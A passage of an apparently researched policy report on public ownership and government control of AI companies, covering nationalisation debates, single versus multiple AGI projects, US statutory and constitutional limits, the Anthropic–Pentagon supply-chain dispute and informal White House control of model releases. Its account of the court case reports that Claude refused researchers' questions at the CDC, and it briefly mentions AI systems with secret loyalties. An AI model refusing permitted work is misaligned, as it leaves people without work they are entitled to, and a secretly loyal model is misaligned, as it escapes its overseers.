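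The comparison is imperfect, because the government built that dam, while private investors have paid for most AI data centres. Other industries also use public research and roads, and repay the public through taxes. Kim's example therefore better supports a public claim to part of the gains than to the whole industry. He also mentions milder options, such as publicly held non-voting shares and a government veto when public safety is at stake.

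Taxes could distribute the money without any public ownership. Supporters of public shareholding reply that shares grow in value along with the company and can carry votes. Votes matter if the aim is to change what the companies do, but they aren't necessary for sharing the wealth.

Government ownership might not transfer much wealth to the public, depending on the price. When a government buys a company at its market value, it pays the current owners for all the profits that investors expect, and the public takes on the risk. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost trillions of dollars, according to Head Topics.

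This may be why none of the main advocates proposes an ordinary purchase. Senator Sanders would take new shares through a levy, and Schneier and his co-author would wait for a collapse. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who first made his case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), would pay nothing. When readers read it as a call for a bailout, he published a clarification, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

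The Fifth Amendment is an obstacle to that plan. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. His case therefore depends more on the argument about military power than on the one about wealth.

### Innovation and political abuse

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, argued against state control in June 2026. He opposes outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", and prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

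Thierer's economic objection is that nobody knows in advance which AI designs and businesses will succeed. Competing companies find out by trying many of them, and most failures cost only their own investors. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and uses to support. Thierer notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, so an official choosing favourites then could easily have missed them.

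Schneier and Sanders point to the success of America's public laboratories in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power. But their programmes usually had a clear goal, such as landing on the Moon. General-purpose AI has thousands of possible uses, many of which customers discover. State direction seems better suited to a single technical push toward superintelligence than to finding uses for ordinary AI. People who think that push is too dangerous will not be persuaded by the prospect of faster innovation.

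Thierer's political objection is stronger. He gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn took over the board and decided that it served the existing airlines so faithfully that the best remedy was to abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With similar power over an AI company, officials could press it to change its models' answers about a war or an election.

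Thierer gives the example of Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, using this kind of pressure by threatening broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Thierer also quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech organisation, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself".

Neither the airline board nor Carr's commission owned the companies it regulated, so these examples show the danger of giving officials wide discretion, whether or not the state holds shares. The regulation that Thierer prefers would be safer only if it gave officials little room to play favourites. US Steel is better evidence against state shareholding, though saving one factory is very different from censorship.

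Supporters of public ownership can reply that private owners also influence their models' answers, perhaps to please advertisers. A user who distrusts one company's model can switch to another's, but switching would not help if the government influenced all the leading companies.

A takeover might also drive away the people the state most needed. Schneier and Sanders would pay top AI researchers civil service salaries and let anyone who objected leave. That is a large risk when rivals bid so heavily for the best people. According to The Cairo Review, even the Chinese government has reason to worry that a nationalised AI developer would lose its best researchers and fall behind. Harris and Harris are more hopeful. They suspect that many of the best researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would accept surveillance and a remote site to work on it, though nobody has tested this.

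### Provoking a race with China

Harris and Harris concede a serious problem with the project they describe. Its data centre would use so much electricity that none of the people they consulted thought the United States could hide it. China would know about the project from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Harris and Harris think sabotage is the most likely form of conflict, but do not rule out nuclear war.

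Harris and Harris's main answer is that the race has already started. In January 2025, China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure (about $137 billion at market exchange rates). They doubt that China's leaders could push much harder than they already do.

The Cairo Review's analysis gives reasons to think that an American state project could help bring about the centralised Chinese project it was supposed to beat. For now, the Chinese state lets its leading developers compete and steers them through regulation, contracts and access to computing power. When Washington draws American developers closer, Beijing has more reason to treat them as part of a military programme and to tighten its control over Chinese developers.

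The danger would also depend on what the American project did. Harris and Harris want it to run offensive operations against rival AI projects from the first day, because the security specialists they interviewed did not believe that defence alone could protect it. A project that only defended itself would give China less cause to retaliate, but if those specialists are right, it would be easier to steal from.

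### One project or several

In a "rough research note" published in December 2024 and updated the following March, Davidson and Hadshar examined these trade-offs by comparing a single Western AGI project with several. This is a slightly different question from whether the state should take control, because a government could also direct several competing projects. They expect AGI developers to work closely with the US government in either case.

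Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, although teams within the merged project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit could be modest, because good regulation might have made that race less intense anyway.

The effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States is six months ahead, it can stop for five months to work on safety and still finish first. If it pooled all the West's chips and stretched the lead to a year, it could stop for eleven months. Going faster early on could therefore let it go more slowly when the danger is greatest.

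But the American lead might not grow. A merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might pool its own chips, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan and cutting off their chip supply. And the United States might refuse to stop even with a longer lead, if the project's whole purpose was to win. Davidson and Hadshar cannot say whether the race would become more or less intense overall.

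They are also unsure whether centralisation would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come sooner and be more serious. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more people and buildings to protect. They think centralisation is more likely to keep the model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

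They are more confident that centralisation would concentrate power, though unsure by how much. Rival developers have the expertise to notice if a competitor's AI is secretly loyal to one person, and a good reason to tell the public. Rivalry encourages companies to sell their best systems sooner and more cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep its best AI to itself, leaving everyone else much weaker by comparison. A centralised project would probably also be closer to the government than any one of several companies, since a president can give more attention to one project than to five.

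A government could require a single project to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But it could later drop that requirement, perhaps under pressure from the project. A company with competitors has to keep selling its products to survive, so it has an incentive to share its models even without a requirement.

Harris and Harris counter that, for anyone who fears concentrated power, the worst outcome would be a superintelligence controlled by China's leader. An American project, they argue, would at least have a chance of working under democratic checks. This would be a strong reason to centralise if centralising made an American victory much more likely. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it would, because China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model weights.

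Events since then have weakened part of Davidson and Hadshar's case for several projects. Anthropic had strong competitors but still kept Mythos from the public, so competition does not guarantee that everyone gets the best AI. The US government has also gained influence over several companies. Five developers that depend on the same officials are less of a check on those officials than five independent ones would be.

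Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They stress that they could easily be wrong. Securing several companies, or regulating the race between them, might prove impossible, and China might not have enough chips to speed up. Someone might also design a single project with effective checks, though Davidson and Hadshar had not yet seen a convincing plan for one. They are firmer in saying that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

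The answer also depends on whether losing control of AI or dictatorship seems more likely. Someone who sees a 50% chance of losing control of AI might accept a higher risk of dictatorship for even a small gain in safety. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a lower chance of losing control and so give more weight to dictatorship, but they have not modelled the trade-off.

The two authors think how well AI projects are run matters more than whether there is one or several, so they favour work that would help in either case, such as better security and ways to stop anyone from giving an AI secret loyalties. A single project could give unchecked power to a few people close to the president, or it could train the basic models and share them with many private companies. Several projects could face rules that waste time and prevent nothing, or they could need a central body's approval before training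 a much more capable AI. Forethought's later proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, prefers an international monopoly, which would also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

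## What United States law lets the government take

A president who wanted to control an AI company would need legal power to seize it or give it orders. Congress has never passed a statute for that purpose, so the government would have to rely on older laws on war production, foreign threats and patents. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the leading case on what a president can do without a statute, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills.

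### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, now for the government. The owners sued, and *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* reached the Supreme Court within weeks. On 2 June the Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. He gave the mills back immediately, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

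Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let presidents take property for defence, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions, and complained that the procedure in one of them was too slow for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes. Black did not accept that Truman could act as commander in chief either, because he thought that keeping private factories running was a matter for lawmakers.

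Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, because he then has his own powers and any that Congress can give him. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he then has only the powers that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

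An executive order seizing OpenAI would probably end up there too. One of the two statutes in the steel case was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which originally let the president requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. OpenAI's owners would argue that Congress had taken the power away on purpose. The government could reply that letting the power expire did not ban seizures, and that the Court has sometimes treated Congress's silence as consent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld the president's suspension of American claims against Iran, part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages, although no statute expressly allowed it. But Congress had tolerated such settlements for well over a century, and it has no similar history of tolerating seizures of software companies.

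The other statute, the Selective Service Act, still contains its seizure power. The president can place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can take over the plant of a company that refuses. This power is a poor fit for a model with millions of civilian users, but it might better fit a military-only model that Congress paid for.

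### What a priority order compels

Title I is the surviving part of the Defense Production Act that worries AI companies most. It lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts for materials and services needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A gearbox factory with a long queue of customers might have to make the army's gearboxes first. The government still pays for them, and the owner keeps the factory.

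The government could likewise require an AI developer to give the Pentagon priority access to its computing power, or to sell the Pentagon a model that other customers can already buy. It is less clear whether the government could order something the company does not sell. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down an order for an item it does not supply, or one it makes only for its own use. It may also refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. A developer could therefore argue that it need not supply its internal models and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. No court has ruled on either argument, and the executive branch could rewrite the rules.

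Congress has also repeatedly extended the act's expiry date. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of the next stopgap funding law, would move the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 22 October he invoked the Defense Production Act to offer financial incentives for oil projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. So the act was almost certainly in force on 4 December 2026, a week before it was due to expire.

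If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but they could arguably place further orders under some existing ones, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone.

### Foreign threats and secret inventions

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. That could include parts of the AI industry, since several developers have foreign investors. But the act permits confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreign people, organisations or countries that took part. It also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and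 a developer might argue that the exemption covers model weights.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include the power to impose tariffs. The case did not involve AI, but a Court that reads "regulate" this narrowly is unlikely to read it as permission to run an American company.

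Secrecy orders have a different weakness. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret and withhold the patent if a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security. About 6,000 of these orders have been in effect in recent years, and an inventor who breaks one can go to prison. But the process starts with a patent application. AI companies keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets, and a company that never files an application gives the Patent Office nothing to classify. (The Atomic Energy Act goes much further for nuclear weapons, since it covers information that the government never owned.)

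Even a valid secrecy order would not give officials the model, and neither would export controls or informal requests to delay a release.

### The price of a taking

If the government has the authority to take a company, the Fifth Amendment still requires it to pay just compensation. Courts usually set this at fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The government must still pay if it leaves the company's managers in place. In 1943, it seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine to prevent a strike but left the company's own people running it. The Supreme Court later made the government pay for losses the mine incurred under government control.

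The government might also have to pay for copying a company's weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A company that lost the secrecy of its weights would have a good claim to payment, even though it still had its own copy.

Buying all of Anthropic at the $1.6 trillion valuation reported in early December 2026 would cost the government nearly a quarter of what it spent in the 2025 fiscal year, which was about $7 trillion.

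$1.6 trillion ÷ $7 trillion ≈ 0.23

The purchase would cost about 23% of a year's total federal spending. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4%, the interest would be $64 billion a year, about two and a half times NASA's budget. The price would be about 180 times the $8.9 billion the government paid for its stake in Intel.

The price could be quite different from a private company's valuation, which comes from investors who bought a small part of it and might not have paid the same price per share for all of it. A court would also value the company as of the day of the taking and ignore any effect of the takeover on that value, so the government would still owe the full amount if half the researchers left the following week.

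The government does not always have to pay before it takes property. Owners can sue for compensation afterwards, and a permanent fund pays judgments against the government without a new vote in Congress. A president who lacked the money to buy a company might therefore be tempted to seize it. But if the president had no legal authority to do so, the owners could ask a court to return the company, as the steel companies did.

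Regulating property is much cheaper for the government than taking it. The main test for when a regulation amounts to a taking comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Courts consider the economic harm to the owner, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. In *Penn Central*, the city had declared Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let the owner build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station at a profit.

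If a law delayed every new frontier model by six months for safety tests, the developers would probably get no compensation. They might lose a lot of money, because models lose value quickly, but they have known for years that safety rules might come, and the law would treat them all alike. A law that permanently barred one company from selling its model while the Pentagon used it would look much more like a taking.

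Proposals for public control of AI companies fall between these cases. Abdul El-Sayed's plan for publicly chosen board majorities would leave investors their shares but take away control that some of them had paid for. Senator Sanders's levy would take half the shares. Its defenders would call it a tax, which courts rarely treat as a taking. Opponents would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it took from their crop, even though the farmers might get some of the proceeds. The levy's defenders have the harder case because the levy would take part of the company itself, but no court has ruled on anything quite like it.

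### Speech and staff

A developer could have objections that compensation would not resolve. If officials ordered it to retrain its model to defend the government's conduct of a war, the developer would argue that the First Amendment stops the government from making people speak. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the websites would be her own speech. A developer likewise makes many choices about what its model should and should not say.

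The government could reply that nobody at the company writes the model's answers, or even sees most of them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Apple raised a related objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. It argued that an order to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone, so the courts never decided the question.

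The objection is strongest against orders about opinions and much weaker against an order to fix a flaw that helps users design a virus. It is weaker still when the government is just a customer, since any buyer can ask for what it wants and go elsewhere if the seller refuses.

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so a government that seized an AI company could not force its researchers to keep working there. It could keep running the existing model with the seized weights and chips. But if a few dozen people are behind the biggest advances, their resignations could make it very hard to build the next model.

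### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Many of these questions came up in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to change its terms for using Anthropic's Claude models. The two sides had been on good terms, and Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and, since July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon planned to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

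Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. WFMD reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed over who should decide how the Pentagon could use Claude. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it.

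The alleged veto was only a contract clause. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not switch off or alter a model once the Pentagon had it. The Pentagon cited a December 2025 meeting at which, it said, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two restrictions. A commander in the middle of an operation might well have considered that a veto.

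On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

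A priority order might have worked. The Pentagon already had the model, and the restrictions were contractual, so the government could have demanded the same service under a contract without the two clauses that imposed them. Anthropic would have replied that the clauses were part of its regular terms of sale. If Claude's training still led it to refuse some requests, the Pentagon would have needed a different model, and the objections about new products and compelled speech would have been much stronger. Hegseth never issued the order, so nobody knows how a court would have ruled.

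Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

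Anthropic warned that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It had to challenge them in two courts because cases under the two statutes go to different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also noted that the government was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's Mythos model while calling the company a threat. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

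The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the second statute during the case. The three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

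On 25 September that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority therefore asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, not whether Anthropic had bad intent. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at another agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this act required malice too.

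That evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The researchers who had trouble were at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The objection to the operation came from a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another supplier. Before Trump and Hegseth acted against the company, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and, in theory, through updates. Lin had found, however, that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

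The two courts disagree most directly about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to a refused contract term. Lin is more convincing on Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems and came before the formal review. The D.C. Circuit is more convincing in allowing the Pentagon to keep a product it distrusts out of its own systems. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

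The government could use the same reasoning against almost any safeguard. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, warning that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

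For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

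The government took no property from Anthropic, so it owed the company no compensation, but it still threatened Anthropic with billions of dollars in losses. A president who wants to change how an AI company behaves may find the company's dependence on government contracts more useful than any power to seize it.

### What only Congress could authorise

Congress has approved the takeover of an industry before. In 1916 it gave the president power to take control of transport in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used that power to take over the railways in December 1917. This approval put Wilson in the strongest of Jackson's categories, unlike Truman, who was in the weakest. In March 1918, Congress passed a law that promised the owners a yearly payment based on their average income over three earlier years and limited how long the government could keep control. The government returned the railways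 in March 1920.

A similar law for AI could revive the requisition power that lapsed in 1953 and appropriate money to buy a company. Congress could also require developers to hand over their most dangerous weights for safekeeping, ban frontier training without a licence, or extend secrecy to research that is never submitted to the Patent Office. Without Congress, a president could not do any of this to an unwilling company, except perhaps in the narrow circumstances that existing statutes cover. Congress could also impose a levy payable in shares, if the courts accepted it as a tax. It could limit the executive as well, for instance by barring the Pentagon from treating an openly stated safety restriction as a supply-chain risk.

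Congress could not abolish the right to just compensation or the First Amendment by ordinary legislation. It would also have trouble forcing AI researchers to stay in their jobs. The Supreme Court has upheld military conscription, but a civilian labour draft would be a much bigger step. Congress did not pass one even when Franklin Roosevelt asked for it during the Second World War.

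## Government control of AI releases without a statute

Although Congress passed none of these laws in 2026, the executive branch gained influence over which AI models companies released and when, mostly by making requests. Companies could in theory refuse, but they knew that the government also controlled contracts, export licences and investigations.

### The Mythos request

Around the end of April 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give any more customers access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was already withholding from the public. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently made the request because they feared that the wrong people would use the model for hacking and because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

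The worry about computing power has little to do with safety. The Defense Production Act lets the government issue priority orders that require a supplier to serve it first, subject to published rules and grounds for refusal. The White House sought a similar advantage without using the act.

Transformer's Shakeel Hashim thinks private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that matter to national security, but he objected to how the White House intervened. It had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have ignored the request, but the Pentagon had blacklisted the company two months earlier, and refusing might have made relations even worse. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

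### The review order of June 2026

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Republicans and the industry called this an overreach, and President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that his White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release without having the power to block them. In early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The leading companies cooperated, partly to avoid harsher measures.

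Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks phoned him to object that such a long wait would hold American companies back in the race with China, and he cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Buntz reports that on 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order, which asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release.

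Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop such models, so they had a direct interest in a shorter review. A few phone calls were enough to stop the order. Companies lobby Congress too, but a bill usually leaves a public record of drafts, amendments and votes.

### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

The government used stronger methods against Anthropic's next major model, Claude Fable 5. In June, Amazon flagged a jailbreak, a way around a model's built-in safeguards. This eventually led to export controls on Anthropic and the suspension of Fable 5. Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A source quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* said an agreed standard might have made the controls unnecessary.

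Axios does not name the law behind the controls, but it is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or shares sensitive technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.

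An export rule can shut down an AI service at home as well as abroad. If the rule bars foreigners from using a model without a licence, the developer has to check every user's nationality or stop offering the model.

The act less clearly covers a model like Fable 5, because Anthropic's customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that renting computing power to foreign customers is not in itself an export, and a developer could argue the same about access to a model. The government could reply that some of the answers are controlled technology, since Commerce already restricts exports of certain hacking tools.

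A developer would have trouble getting a court to decide the question. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual review of agency action, so a company could mainly argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the act. If the act covers online access, the president has Congress's authorization, which Truman lacked in the steel case. If it doesn't, the controls on Fable 5 had little more legal support than the Mythos request.

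### Reviews before later releases

By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both obtained what Axios calls "nods from the government" before releasing their latest models widely. They had dealt with several agencies, which sometimes disagreed. Sam Altman said on CNBC that the talks before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were "a very productive process". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, complained of "far too much confusion".

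The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. If so, officials had made no formal decision that anyone could appeal, even though they had negotiated with the company beforehand.

The June order called for a voluntary framework by 1 August, but the policy writer Anton Leicht reported that month in *Locked Down* that the administration had refused to publish it. Leicht does not think officials are acting out of malice. He expects states to take more control of AI because the security risks are real, but fears that intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" will end up exercising that control.

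### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. It also promised to have an internal team check that these controls worked, an outside auditor check them again, and an independent committee of the board receive reports from both.

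None of these commitments gives the government a veto over releases, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. The Accord is not legally enforceable, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a company's broken public promise as deception.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust liability. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A president's signature does not exempt anyone from antitrust law, though Congress could grant an exemption.

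Trump also ordered the executive branch that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its letters and other non-statutory documents. The order created no new power over AI companies, because a president cannot change a statute by changing the terms his staff use. But he also told officials to draft a legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition that covered all AI, a later law written for the most dangerous systems could also apply to simple ones such as spam filters.

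On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic therefore has to deal with a body that includes Hegseth and Michael, its opponents in the Pentagon dispute.

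The Force had 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI's risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The Force's reported charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

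Clayton expects rules to emerge through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. But both bodies act under detailed statutes, and the companies they regulate can challenge many of their orders in court. Representative Lori Trahan similarly objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

### The constitutional objection

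A president is free to ask a company for a favour, but a constitutional problem arises when the company has good reason to fear punishment for refusing. The request then has much the same effect as an order, but Congress has not voted on it and officials have published no standard for it. Because the requirements are unwritten, a company cannot easily prove that it met them or that officials treated a rival more leniently.

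Informal pressure is also much harder to challenge. The Supreme Court could make Truman return the steel mills because he had formally seized them. In April 1962, US Steel raised its prices by $6 a ton, and President Kennedy denounced the increase. His administration opened antitrust inquiries and moved to shift military orders to companies that had not raised prices. US Steel withdrew the increase within three days. Kennedy had never ordered it to lower its prices, so there was no order for a court to strike down.

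People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which mostly covers final decisions with legal consequences. An official's phone call pressuring a company rarely qualifies. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act does not cover the president's own decisions. A company that gives in also has little reason to sue officials whose goodwill it will need for its next model.

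Customers might be more willing to sue, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard that is. Social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or was likely to cause more. A hospital that wanted Mythos to test its own software would have the same difficulty, since Anthropic was already restricting access for its own reasons.

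Courts have been more willing to act when officials use informal pressure against speech. A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and the police followed up with visits. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views.

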